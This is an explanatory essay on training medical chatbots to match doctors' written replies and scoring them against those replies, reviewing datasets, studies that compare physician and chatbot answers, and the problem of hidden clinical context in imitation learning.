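# Doctors' replies as a target for medical chatbots: what matching them does and does not guarantee

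## How chatbots are trained on and scored against doctors' replies

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Early ones followed scripts or retrieved the closest match from a set of prepared answers (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, 2025). Current ones run on large language models, which compose text by predicting one word after another. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

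General training on web text does not establish what counts as a good answer to a patient, so developers have to supply a standard. Doctors had already answered many patients in writing, so developers could train a model to reproduce those answers and score its answers by how closely they matched. A doctor's written answer used for either purpose is called a reference reply.

### Where the replies come from

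Some reference replies come from public forums, often r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can describe a medical problem and verified clinicians respond. The MedRedQA dataset holds 51,000 question-and-answer pairs posted there between July 2013 and April 2022. According to *MedRedFlag* (2026), the moderators forbid pseudoscience, AI-written content and payment for answers, so the doctors are volunteers. They usually know only what the poster has written. MedRedQA favours the replies with the most upvotes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) treats those votes as a sign of consensus on quality, though voters don't need medical training. Long exchanges are rare. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) filtered about 1.8 million posts down to 2,437 threads between a patient and a physician.

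Commercial consultation sites are a much bigger source. A patient submits a question, usually for a fee, and a doctor working for the site answers it. *MedDialog* (2020) gathered 257,454 English consultations from two such sites, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, and 1,145,231 Chinese ones. The English set has as many doctors' messages as consultations, or one question and one answer each. If the doctor asked a question in reply, the record does not include the patient's response. Chinese records can run longer. The 17,864 dialogues in *MedDG* (2020), from the site Doctor Chunyu, average more than twenty messages. *MedDG* covers only gastroenterology, partly because first advice on stomach and bowel complaints depends less on examining the patient than first advice in other fields does.

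Hospitals have a third source of doctors' replies in their patient portals, the secure messaging systems attached to medical records. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) extracted 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from 610,000 portal messages at one American academic hospital. The replies are brief, averaging 55 words in a sample of 300 that clinicians had sent during their ordinary work.

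A doctor replying through a patient portal may also draw on information outside the message, such as the patient's chart or a visit the week before. Anything the doctor knew when replying that is missing from the model's input is hidden context. Seegmiller and colleagues tried to reduce it by attaching a chart summary to every message. A forum doctor knows less about the patient, so there is far less hidden context but also less information on which to base the reply.

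### Predicting the doctor's next word

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to predict, word by word, the replies in a set of examples. Developers start with a model that already handles general language and give it a patient's message. The model assigns a probability to every word that could open the reply, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word the doctor wrote. The program then supplies that word, repeats the process for the second word, and continues to the end of the reply. It does this for every example, often going through the whole set several times.

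The quantity that this procedure drives down, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the patient's message, *y*ₜ is word number *t* of the doctor's reply, *T* is the length of the reply and *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers. (Real systems count in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In plain terms: for each word of the reply, take minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word, given the message and the words so far, and add up the results. Suppose a doctor wrote "It looks like you have muscle spasm or strain." If the model, having reached "muscle", gives "spasm" a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6.

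This formula doesn't include the patient's health, so a reply counts the same whether it cured someone or sent them to intensive care. It also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. If the doctor wrote "600 mg" and the model gave "600" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.6 whether the remaining probability was on 400, a smaller dose, or on 6,000, a dangerous one.

Machine-learning researchers knew of this weakness before anyone built a medical chatbot this way. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the objective treats an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym as the same kind of error, and that it trains a model to imitate every example, including bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) repeats both criticisms of the objective, which had become standard by then. The patient's health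 can influence this training only indirectly, through the doctor, who presumably wrote the reply with it in mind.

### ChatDoctor

The best-documented early example is ChatDoctor, which Li, Li and colleagues (*ChatDoctor*, 2023) built on LLaMA-7B, a freely available Meta model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on 52,000 general instructions and answers from Stanford's Alpaca project so that it could hold a conversation, then fine-tuned it on about 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic. They chose real exchanges because patients describe symptoms loosely, and they expected machine-made dialogues to be too specific and too uniform. They filtered out very short conversations automatically, removed replies with errors by hand, and corrected the rest with grammar software. The fine-tuning took three hours on six graphics processors.

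The team tested ChatDoctor and the ChatGPT of the time on questions from the other site, iCliniq, and took the replies of iCliniq's doctors as "ground truth". They used BERTScore, a similarity score, which measures how closely a chatbot's text resembles a reference reply in wording or meaning. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT 0.8406. With so many questions, this difference of 0.004 was highly statistically significant, but scores varied from one question to the next by more than three times as much. The rest of the published evaluation consists of worked examples. The team concluded from this that ChatDoctor was significantly better at giving accurate advice, but added that it was for academic research only and that any clinical use would need further safeguards, including expert evaluation.

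In one of those examples, someone doing shoulder presses had felt a sharp pain near the spine, which now returned with every breath, and asked whether to go to urgent care. The iCliniq doctor diagnosed a muscle spasm or strain and recommended ibuprofen and rest. ChatGPT recommended urgent care. ChatDoctor attributed the pain to a strained muscle and recommended ibuprofen and warm compresses, and Li and colleagues noted with approval that its answer was the closer of the two to the doctor's. But the doctor had also told the patient to get help immediately if the pain was seriously disturbing their breathing. ChatDoctor's answer left out this warning, which was the most important part of the doctor's reply if the diagnosis was wrong. Doctors call this kind of advice safety-netting: telling a patient which changes should make them seek help, and how fast.

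### What has replaced copying, and what has not

Other teams soon trained chatbots on text that doctors had only partly written. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model, was trained on both doctors' replies and ChatGPT's. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the terse replies in 70,000 Chinese doctor-patient dialogues in a fuller, friendlier style, then trained their model on the rewritten dialogues.

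Leading general chatbots now learn how to answer medical questions differently. Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers written by OpenAI's models by June 2026, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one case. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can use rubrics to grade more answers than any panel of doctors could.

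Rubrics can also steer training through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program adjusts it towards those that score higher. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) trains health models on rubric scores this way. The approach builds on work like that of Stiennon and colleagues, who scored summaries of Reddit posts by human preference. Their readers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, fine-tuned to copy the references, was preferred 43% of the time. Training towards a score avoids one limit of copying, which is that the model has trouble doing better than its examples.

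Reference replies are still in use. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, takes 19 of its 87 tasks from online consultations and grades models against the reference answers that came with each dataset. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned models on 144,000 portal replies to draft responses for clinicians to correct. Their model judge checks, sentence by sentence, how much of the clinician's own reply the draft already contains, and counts what the clinician would have to add or delete. The clinician's reply is a sensible standard here because the team wanted to measure how much editing a given clinician would do, which it explicitly distinguishes from the draft's quality.

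In China, some chatbots imitate individual doctors. *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (姚, 2026), an *Economic Daily* article, reports that more than 2,000 doctors have opened AI doubles of themselves on Afu, a health app from the technology company Ant Group. For an earlier batch of Ant's agents, the South China Morning Post reported that each doctor's own team did the training. Afu's doubles offer health information and do not diagnose. A separate system from a Tsinghua University team is more involved in clinical work. Its doubles of nearly 200 doctors learn to reproduce the doctors' reasoning and working habits, and the developers track how often doctors adopt the output and how much they edit it.

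### Three meanings of "matching a doctor"

A developer who reports that a chatbot matches doctors may mean that it writes text similar to theirs, which is all that ChatDoctor's test measured.

Another claim may be that a chatbot reaches the same decision as a doctor. The usual measure is an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two reach the same decision, however they word it. This rate depends heavily on how finely the decisions are categorized. In another of the ChatDoctor examples, a patient with a history of retinal detachment woke from a nap with blurred vision in one eye. The iCliniq doctor told the patient to rush to an emergency department, while ChatDoctor recommended seeing an ophthalmologist "soon". The two answers agree if the only categories are "see a doctor" and "stay at home", but not if the categories also distinguish urgency, which matters a great deal with a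 detaching retina.

The third possible claim is that people who judge the chatbot's answers rate them as highly as doctors' replies. OpenAI asked physicians to reply to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and had a separate panel of physicians compare their replies with the models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion and found that it missed fewer red flags. These ratings don't measure similarity to the doctor's reply, since an answer has to differ from that reply to be better. However, ratings mix several qualities. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians scored drafts for 51 patient messages and preferred those from two hospital-run systems to those from Epic, a maker of medical-records software. The gap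 was widest in completeness and empathy and narrower in correctness.

A chatbot that words its replies like a doctor may not make the same decisions, so the two claims need separate evidence. Two replies can share nearly every word but differ over whether the patient should go to hospital, and doctors can express the same decision in very different words.

### The argument for matching

The case for building and testing chatbots this way comes down to four premises.

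1. The recorded replies are correct and complete.
2. The model receives the information the doctor relied on.
3. Likeness to one doctor's reply tracks clinical quality.
4. A good reply leads to good care.

Therefore a chatbot that matches doctors gives safe and useful advice.

Li and colleagues infer from a higher similarity score that the advice is more accurate. This inference requires at least the first and third premises, though they do not lay the argument out this way.

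Each premise can fail while the others hold. A doctor's recorded reply can contain an error of commission, meaning it recommends something likely to do more harm than good. It can also contain an error of omission, meaning it leaves out advice or an action the patient needed, and a model that copies the reply faithfully will leave it out too. Such errors are hard for patients to notice. *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* gives the example of someone with abdominal pain and fever, possibly from appendicitis, who loses time because a model's recommendation is incomplete.

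The second premise fails when a clinician writes "Your iron levels look normal" while looking at the blood test, but the model has only the patient's question. Training on that reply teaches the model to give the reassurance without seeing the test. The third premise is doubtful because Seegmiller and colleagues found that good doctors answer the same message differently. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have saved the second only about 24% of the editing. The fourth premise may not hold either, because a reply has no effect until somebody reads it, understands it and acts on it.

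Still, there are good reasons to use doctors' replies as a target. Doctors train for years, can lose their licences, and are accountable for what they tell patients. Unlike answers to examination questions, their replies address real complaints in the words patients use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, valued the replies for their accuracy, and also because doctors asked about symptoms and committed to a diagnosis, whereas the ChatGPT of that year gave general advice and rarely asked anything. Public datasets already contain more than a million such replies, while someone with medical knowledge has to write a new rubric for each case, an expense that Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues name as a main obstacle.

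Of the advantages of using doctors' replies as a target, accountability transfers least well to a chatbot. A doctor who sends a reply is accountable to the patient for it. The *Economic Daily* article quotes Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou who used to manage at most 10,000 consultations a year. His AI double handled 3.68 million in one year. The double has no licence, and Chinese law does not yet specify how the doctor, hospital and technology company would share responsibility if its advice were wrong.

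## Are doctors' recorded replies good enough to copy?

The argument for matching assumes that the recorded replies are correct and complete. Researchers can test this by asking experts to rate a doctor's and a chatbot's answers to the same question without knowing who wrote which. Most such studies aim to rank the chatbot, but a developer choosing what to copy should look just as closely at the doctors' scores, because a doctor's reply can score higher than a weak chatbot's and still leave out something the patient needed.

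### Volunteers on a forum

The best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest because its chatbot dates from 2022. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs in October 2022 and put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They shuffled the doctor's and the chatbot's answers and cut giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Three clinicians from a team of five then rated each pair. The clinicians preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 ratings.

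The doctors' own scores are less dated. When the team averaged the three ratings for each reply, 27% of the doctors' replies scored below "acceptable" for quality, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's. Only 22% of the doctors' replies scored "good" or better, compared with 78.5% of ChatGPT's. MedRedQA comes from the same forum, so a model trained on it learns from replies much like these.

The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One poster had splashed bleach into an eye and feared going blind. The doctor thought the poster would be fine, said to flush the eye after any contact with a chemical, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said to rinse for at least 15 minutes and to see a doctor for symptoms such as marked pain or a change in vision. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer. Nothing in the doctor's reply is wrong, but it makes an error of omission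 by leaving out safety-netting, which is advice on when to seek further care.

### How much of the preference was length and tone?

Robert Shmerling, a physician who reviewed the study in Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, was not convinced. The raters had used untested, subjective criteria, and nobody had separately checked the answers for accuracy. Longer answers may seem more caring simply because they are longer, and the raters could probably tell from length and style which answers came from the chatbot. Ayers and colleagues had conceded most of this, and added that the raters were co-authors.

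Some of the study's published examples support the criticism. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The forum doctor listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The raters scored this reply above ChatGPT's for quality, 4.67 to 4.33 out of 5, yet all three preferred ChatGPT's, which had twice the empathy score. In another case, the poster described bleeding, a painful swelling and a bad smell. The doctor suggested an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket that forms near the tailbone, and advised a visit to primary or urgent care. ChatGPT listed haemorrhoids, fissures, abscesses and cancer among the possible causes but never named the cyst, and its reply still scored higher for quality. Nobody examined the poster, so the doctor may have been wrong, but the raters seem to have rewarded a long list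 over a specific suggestion.

Ayers and colleagues checked how much length mattered by looking only at the doctors' longer replies. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71% when the doctor's reply was above the median length and to 62% when it was in the longest quarter. Length therefore explains part of the preference. It may explain more than these figures show, because the longest quarter included replies as short as 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average.

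*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) compared clinicians' and AI answers to patient-portal messages. Readers were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when the replies were longer. The AI's answers were nearly six times as long on average, but their length made no difference to satisfaction. One plausible explanation is that extra words help only until a reply has covered the question.

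In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), 1,454 American adults each read one reply from a sample of 65 of the AskDocs exchanges. The researchers told some readers that a doctor had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the truth. ChatGPT's replies scored higher than the doctors' whichever the readers believed. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.19 out of 5 for quality of information when readers thought a doctor had written them, and 3.94 when they thought a chatbot had. At least for lay readers, a quality rating evidently depends partly on who they think wrote the reply.

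Ruben and colleagues also had research assistants code the replies without knowing their source. The assistants found that the doctors' replies were much more hurried, were less likely to acknowledge the patient's feelings, and gave less encouragement to follow up. Encouragement to follow up is partly tone, but it is also medical advice. The critics are right that length and warmth can sway a rater who should be judging correctness. But Premise 1 also requires replies to be complete, and a short reply can actually be worse in that respect.

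Newer models have widened the gap on this forum. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, took the 50 latest health questions on r/AskDocs in June 2025, each with the most upvoted reply from an account tagged as a physician's. They put the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that August. Four medical practitioners, who did not know which model had written which AI answer, rated every answer in ten domains. In nine of the ten, they rated the physicians' replies negatively at least 45% of the time. The physicians' replies were rated significantly worse than the models' in every domain, including accuracy and safety, except citing sources.

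The scoring method put brief replies at a disadvantage. Raters started from the lowest mark, and the final mark in each domain reflected the worst flaw they found. Cornelisse and colleagues also warn that the replies are examples of what the public can read online, not a benchmark of physicians' performance. That warning is fair for doctors in general, but a developer who trains a chatbot on such replies is still using them as a benchmark.

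### Specialists answering in their own field

Forum volunteers are an easy target. Specialists answering questions about their own field should give premise 1 a better chance.

*MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025) used 103 questions from EXABO, an advice forum that a European expert network runs for people with rare lung diseases. In mid-2024, four physicians with no connection to the forum rated answers from GPT-4 and the forum's doctors. They did not know that AI was involved and could not compare answers to the same question side by side, which makes this one of the better-blinded studies. On a five-point scale for correctness, GPT-4 averaged 4.24 and the forum's doctors 3.70. The doctors' average falls between 3, which means several non-critical mistakes or omissions, and 4, which means "mostly correct" with minor inaccuracies.

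The researchers helped GPT-4 by giving it documents on these diseases from Orphanet, a reference database. The same documents helped BioMistral 7B much less. The team fine-tuned this small open medical model on them, but it scored 3.25, below the doctors. Copying doctors' replies could therefore improve one model's answers but make another's worse.

*Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance* (Makino, She and colleagues, 2025) used 66 questions about daily life, collected in Kyoto from 16 patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. GPT-4o answered them, as did one electrophysiologist (a cardiologist who specializes in heart rhythm), who could use the internet. Five other electrophysiologists judged the answers to 20 of the questions without knowing the source, making 100 yes-or-no judgements of each respondent on each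 criterion. They found the doctor's answers in line with scientific consensus in 80% of judgements and GPT-4o's in 88%. They found incorrect content in 23% of judgements for the doctor and 12% for GPT-4o.

Neither difference is statistically significant, but with 20 questions and a single doctor, the study was unlikely to detect one of this size. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Raters found incorrect content in 10% of their judgements of the doctor's answers on general lifestyle, but in 45% on diet, where GPT-4o did about as badly. Diet is not an electrophysiologist's main subject, and Makino and colleagues acknowledge that the raters had limited expertise in nutrition, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements among non-experts. Either way, a specialist's reply is a less reliable example to copy when the question is outside the specialty.

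Doctors' answers received their highest absolute ratings in a German study of weight-loss surgery. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, gathered 200 real questions from support groups and clinic visits in early 2024. Two specialists and GPT-4o answered them, and a third specialist rated the answers and corrected any errors without knowing the source. He found the two sets similar in accuracy and completeness. He corrected nine of the doctors' answers (4.5%) and 13 of GPT-4o's (6.5%), a difference too small to rank them. One of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Another called the gastric band an alternative to bypass surgery without saying that surgeons now seldom use it.

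The 189 patients who rated the same answers saw a much bigger difference. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 64.9% of the time and the doctors' 18.5%, and rated GPT-4o's as more complete, 4.5 to 3.4. The doctors had spent about a minute on an easy question and two on a hard one, and their answers were less than half as long. One expert checking for errors and patients looking for a full answer can judge the same reply quite differently.

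The choice of questions also matters. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), chatbots gave more accurate and more complete answers than a group of experts, with fewer misleading or potentially harmful ones. But the researchers had deliberately chosen general questions that they expected chatbots to answer correctly.

### A case where the doctors won easily

Hannover Medical School runs a drug information centre that other clinicians can consult about their patients' medicines. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave 70 consecutive queries from mid-2023, nearly all about individual patients, to the free version of ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience compared its answers with the centre's and preferred the centre's in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases, respectively. They reported factual errors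 in 6%, 7% and 17% of the centre's answers and in 46%, 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's.

This is close to the reverse of the AskDocs result, with the same generation of chatbot. Length cannot explain why the centre's doctors did better, because their answers were much shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. Whatever advantage long answers have, it was not enough to make up for poor quality.

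The Hannover answers were produced very differently from those on r/AskDocs. A team of physicians and pharmacists drafted each one, then a senior physician discussed it with them and approved it. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that an answer usually took between 30 minutes and two hours. The questions were also harder for a chatbot. Health professionals asked about interactions and doses in people already taking several drugs, and the researchers entered the questions in German without explaining the clinicians' abbreviations.

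Prejudice may explain some of the result. All three raters were co-authors, and they could tell which answers were ChatGPT's almost every time. Still, two colleagues who had not taken part in the ratings picked out the worst errors, and these do not look like matters of taste. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. It also recommended monitoring newer blood thinners with a clotting test that does not suit them.

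The centre's process was careful, but its worst errors were all omissions, whereas ChatGPT made errors in what it said. One of the centre's answers did not address the added risk of bleeding when a patient takes aspirin with tinzaparin, a blood thinner. Another did not mention that the blood-pressure drug moxonidine can cause depression. A third left out that ramipril, also for blood pressure, can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone who is also taking potassium.

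The ranking is out of date, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and its errors are a poor guide to how current models would handle the same queries. The ranking was uncertain even at the time. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of a similar service in which raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the doctors' for 39 of 49 queries, and GPT-4's for 48. That study is the weaker of the two, because its raters were neither independent nor blinded. Premise 1 depends on the error rates for Hannover's own answers, which are the same whichever chatbot is tested.

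Those rates are uncertain too, because the raters agreed poorly about what counted as an error. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.94 for which answer was better but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. Some raters' comments treated omissions as errors. The most experienced rater found three times as many errors in the doctors' answers as the least experienced. A study that relies on a junior rater, or on only one rater, may therefore undercount the errors in doctors' replies.

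Agreement can be much worse than this. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), five clinicians rated answers from several AI systems and a Google search. The reliability of a single clinician's rating was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging all five raised it only to 0.38. Small differences in quality scores mean little when raters disagree that much.

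### The pattern across studies

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025, including the one on AskDocs. None was a randomized trial. The clearest finding was that raters scored the models higher than the doctors on empathy, by about one standard deviation in pooled data from the four studies with usable figures, which is a large effect.

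Results for usefulness and preference were less consistent. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, raters found ChatGPT more empathetic but the physicians more useful, and they preferred the physicians' answers more often, 47% to 35%. Among 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, satisfaction with ChatGPT's and physicians' answers did not differ. The review provides little evidence about correctness because Richter and colleagues left out studies that measured only accuracy. Its firmest result is therefore about empathy, the quality that matters least for premise 1.

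One of the ten, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), did look at correctness. It took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, and put them to GPT-4 in August 2023. According to Richter and colleagues, physicians rated GPT-4's answers 4.51 out of 5 for correctness and the specialists' 3.55, and found fewer harmful suggestions in GPT-4's. Patients could not tell which answers were potentially harmful. This is a problem for any dataset that picks its reference replies by popularity, as MedRedQA does with upvotes, because readers may well vote for a harmful reply.

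### What makes a reply worth copying

The time doctors spend on a reply seems to matter a great deal. The replies that did best against a chatbot took up to two hours and were reviewed by a second person, while the ones that did worst were a few lines from volunteers. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that time was the cause. More time also doesn't guarantee that doctors will outdo a current model. The physicians in OpenAI's comparison had as long as they liked, and their replies were still rated below those of GPT-5.5 Instant. But a doctor clearing an inbox writes a different kind of reply from one paid to answer carefully, and most training sets consist of replies doctors wrote during ordinary work.

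Specialist knowledge helps more with questions that need it, such as Hannover's on drug interactions, than with those that don't, such as Kyoto's on diet. What the patient wants from the reply also matters. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 records of written consultations between Chinese oncologists and their patients, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages in mid-2024. Three oncologists assessed both sets of replies in random order. When patients wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a scan, 97.3% of GPT-4's answers were fully complete, against 93.6% of the doctors', with no significant difference in accuracy. When patients wanted a decision about treatment, the doctors were slightly more accurate, and 2.0% of their replies could have led to harm, against 3.1% of GPT-4's.

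These are the best marks that doctors' recorded replies get in any of the comparisons, but they probably overstate how good doctors' replies usually are. Bai and colleagues invited 60 oncologists, and the 17 who took part supplied their own records. Even so, the assessors judged that 26 of the doctors' 2,364 explanations left out something of major clinical significance.

Some replies were only meant to start a consultation. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026), the physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, while the chatbots immediately listed possible explanations. Asking questions first is often good practice, but a rater who judges such a reply as an answer will score it lower. A model that copies these replies from single-exchange records, like MedDialog's English ones, will also not learn how to continue the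 consultation once the patient responds.

If 27% of the replies in a training set are less than acceptable, a model that reproduces them faithfully will give a less than acceptable reply 27% of the time. Some replies will also be much worse than the average. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026), clinicians' answers averaged 3.58 out of 5, compared with 4.37 for an AI system's, and varied more from one answer to the next.

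Training on many doctors' replies may dilute some individual mistakes. If one doctor in fifty confuses two drugs, the model learns to give the wrong name a low probability. But training does not dilute shared habits in this way. If most doctors on a forum end their replies without saying when to seek help, training pushes the model to do the same.

Developers can remove bad replies or correct them. NOHARM, a benchmark for the safety of medical advice, corrected real specialists' replies. But someone has to decide what a good reply contains, and that can't be determined from the recorded replies alone. A model that perfectly reproduced the Hannover centre's answers would not call insulin a painkiller, but it would still not mention potassium to the doctor whose patient was taking ramipril.

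## What the doctor knew and the model cannot see

A correct and complete reply can still be a bad one for a model to copy if it depends on information the model doesn't have. Premise 2, that the model receives the information the doctor relied on, is closer to true for forum replies than for portal replies. But developers face an awkward choice, because raters marked down the forum replies for quality.

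### What a model learns from messages alone

Let *x* be the patient's message and *y* the doctor's reply, as in the loss formula, and let *c* be the hidden context. The doctor's reply is a draw from *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability of each reply given both the message and the context. The model has to predict it from *x* alone. For any one message, its average loss over many examples is

$$-\sum_c p(c \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, c)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

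where

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the context. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the average of what doctors reply to everyone who might send that message, weighted by how common each context is. More data makes the model's estimate of this average more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the right answer for a particular patient.

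Suppose a hundred patients send the same message, asking whether to keep taking a tablet that is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. In 70 cases the chart shows good kidney function, and the doctor writes "Your kidney tests look fine, so continue." In the other 30 the doctor writes "Your kidney tests have got worse, so stop." Every reply is right, so premise 1 holds completely.

A model trained on these replies learns to give "continue" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.3, matching the doctors' proportions, because those probabilities minimize its average loss on that choice. That loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option 0.5 and 0.76 for one that gives "continue" 0.9.

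If the chatbot always gives the likeliest reply, it tells all 100 patients to continue and is wrong for 30. If it picks replies at random according to their probabilities, it matches the doctors' proportions but is wrong for 42 patients on average, telling 21 with weak kidneys to continue and 21 with healthy kidneys to stop. Either way, it may write "your kidney tests look fine" without having any test results.

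A model that can't see the chart should ask for the test result. No doctor in the example asked for it, because they all already had it, so training pushes the model's probability of asking towards zero.

### When copying is safe

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) study the same problem outside medicine in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. In their example, a program learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watches. In a simplified version where every quantity is a yes or a no, the driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. A program that perfectly reproduces how the driver behaves at each recorded position and speed scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

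They prove two results about when copying works. The first applies when the learner sees everything the expert's choice depended on, and no unrecorded factor influences both that choice and anything else in the situation. Copying the expert's choices then produces the same outcomes the expert gets, even if nobody recorded them. This result is the best theoretical defence of training on doctors' replies, and forum replies come closest to meeting its conditions.

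The second result covers a learner that sees less than the expert. In that case, copying carries a guarantee if and only if the learner can see some set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's choice and the outcome, apart from the effect of the choice itself. Some hidden context is therefore harmless. If a doctor chooses between two equivalent brands of a drug based on which one the hospital pharmacy stocks, the stock affects the reply but not the patient's health, so a model that mixes up the brands does no damage. But kidney function affects both the reply and what the tablet does to the patient, so copying carries no guarantee when the model can't see it.

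These theorems concern a single decision and assume a correct diagram of what influences what. Failing the second test doesn't mean that every copy will do badly. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual probabilities in the data can sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone rules it out. That can't happen in the kidney example, because the messages are identical and any rule based on them must treat all 100 patients alike. The theorems guarantee only that the copy matches the expert's outcomes, whether those are good or bad.

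Later work relaxes some of these limits. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish facts that only the expert saw from noise hidden from both expert and learner, and they use the history of earlier steps to correct for hidden causes. A dataset with one question and one answer per patient has no earlier steps to use for this correction.

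### Treating a guess as evidence

A second fault appears when a model builds on its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without the prize's location, learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it can only guess, but it then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

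Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's choice is evidence of nothing. Ordinary prediction uses *P*(*c* | *a*), the probability of the hidden fact *c* given the action *a*. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), which leaves the probability of the hidden fact unchanged:

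$$P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(c)$$

They also simulated a task in which a model chose among five slot machines by imitating an expert who usually played the best one. When the model treated its own plays as evidence, it mostly played the same wrong machine in two of three runs. With the correction, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the problem, but the mechanism follows from the mathematics.

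When a doctor's reply says "your kidney tests look fine", that is strong evidence that the tests were fine. If the model writes the same sentence without having seen any results, the words that follow will still resemble what doctors told patients with healthy kidneys. If the patient then asks about a higher dose, the invented test result is already in the conversation, and it reads just like a sentence from someone who had seen the chart.

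According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small when the visible text already reveals the hidden fact, as when the patient types in the kidney result. It can be large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more. They argue that, without assumptions about the hidden cause, no number of recorded demonstrations can fix the problem in general. The recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's choices. Their remedy needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to the model's choices during training.

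### How often models cite what they have not seen

Radiologists compare a new X-ray with older ones and write phrases such as "new from prior exam", but developers often train models on a single image and its report. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, identified this kind of training data as the source of models' references to non-existent earlier reports. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports contained such references.

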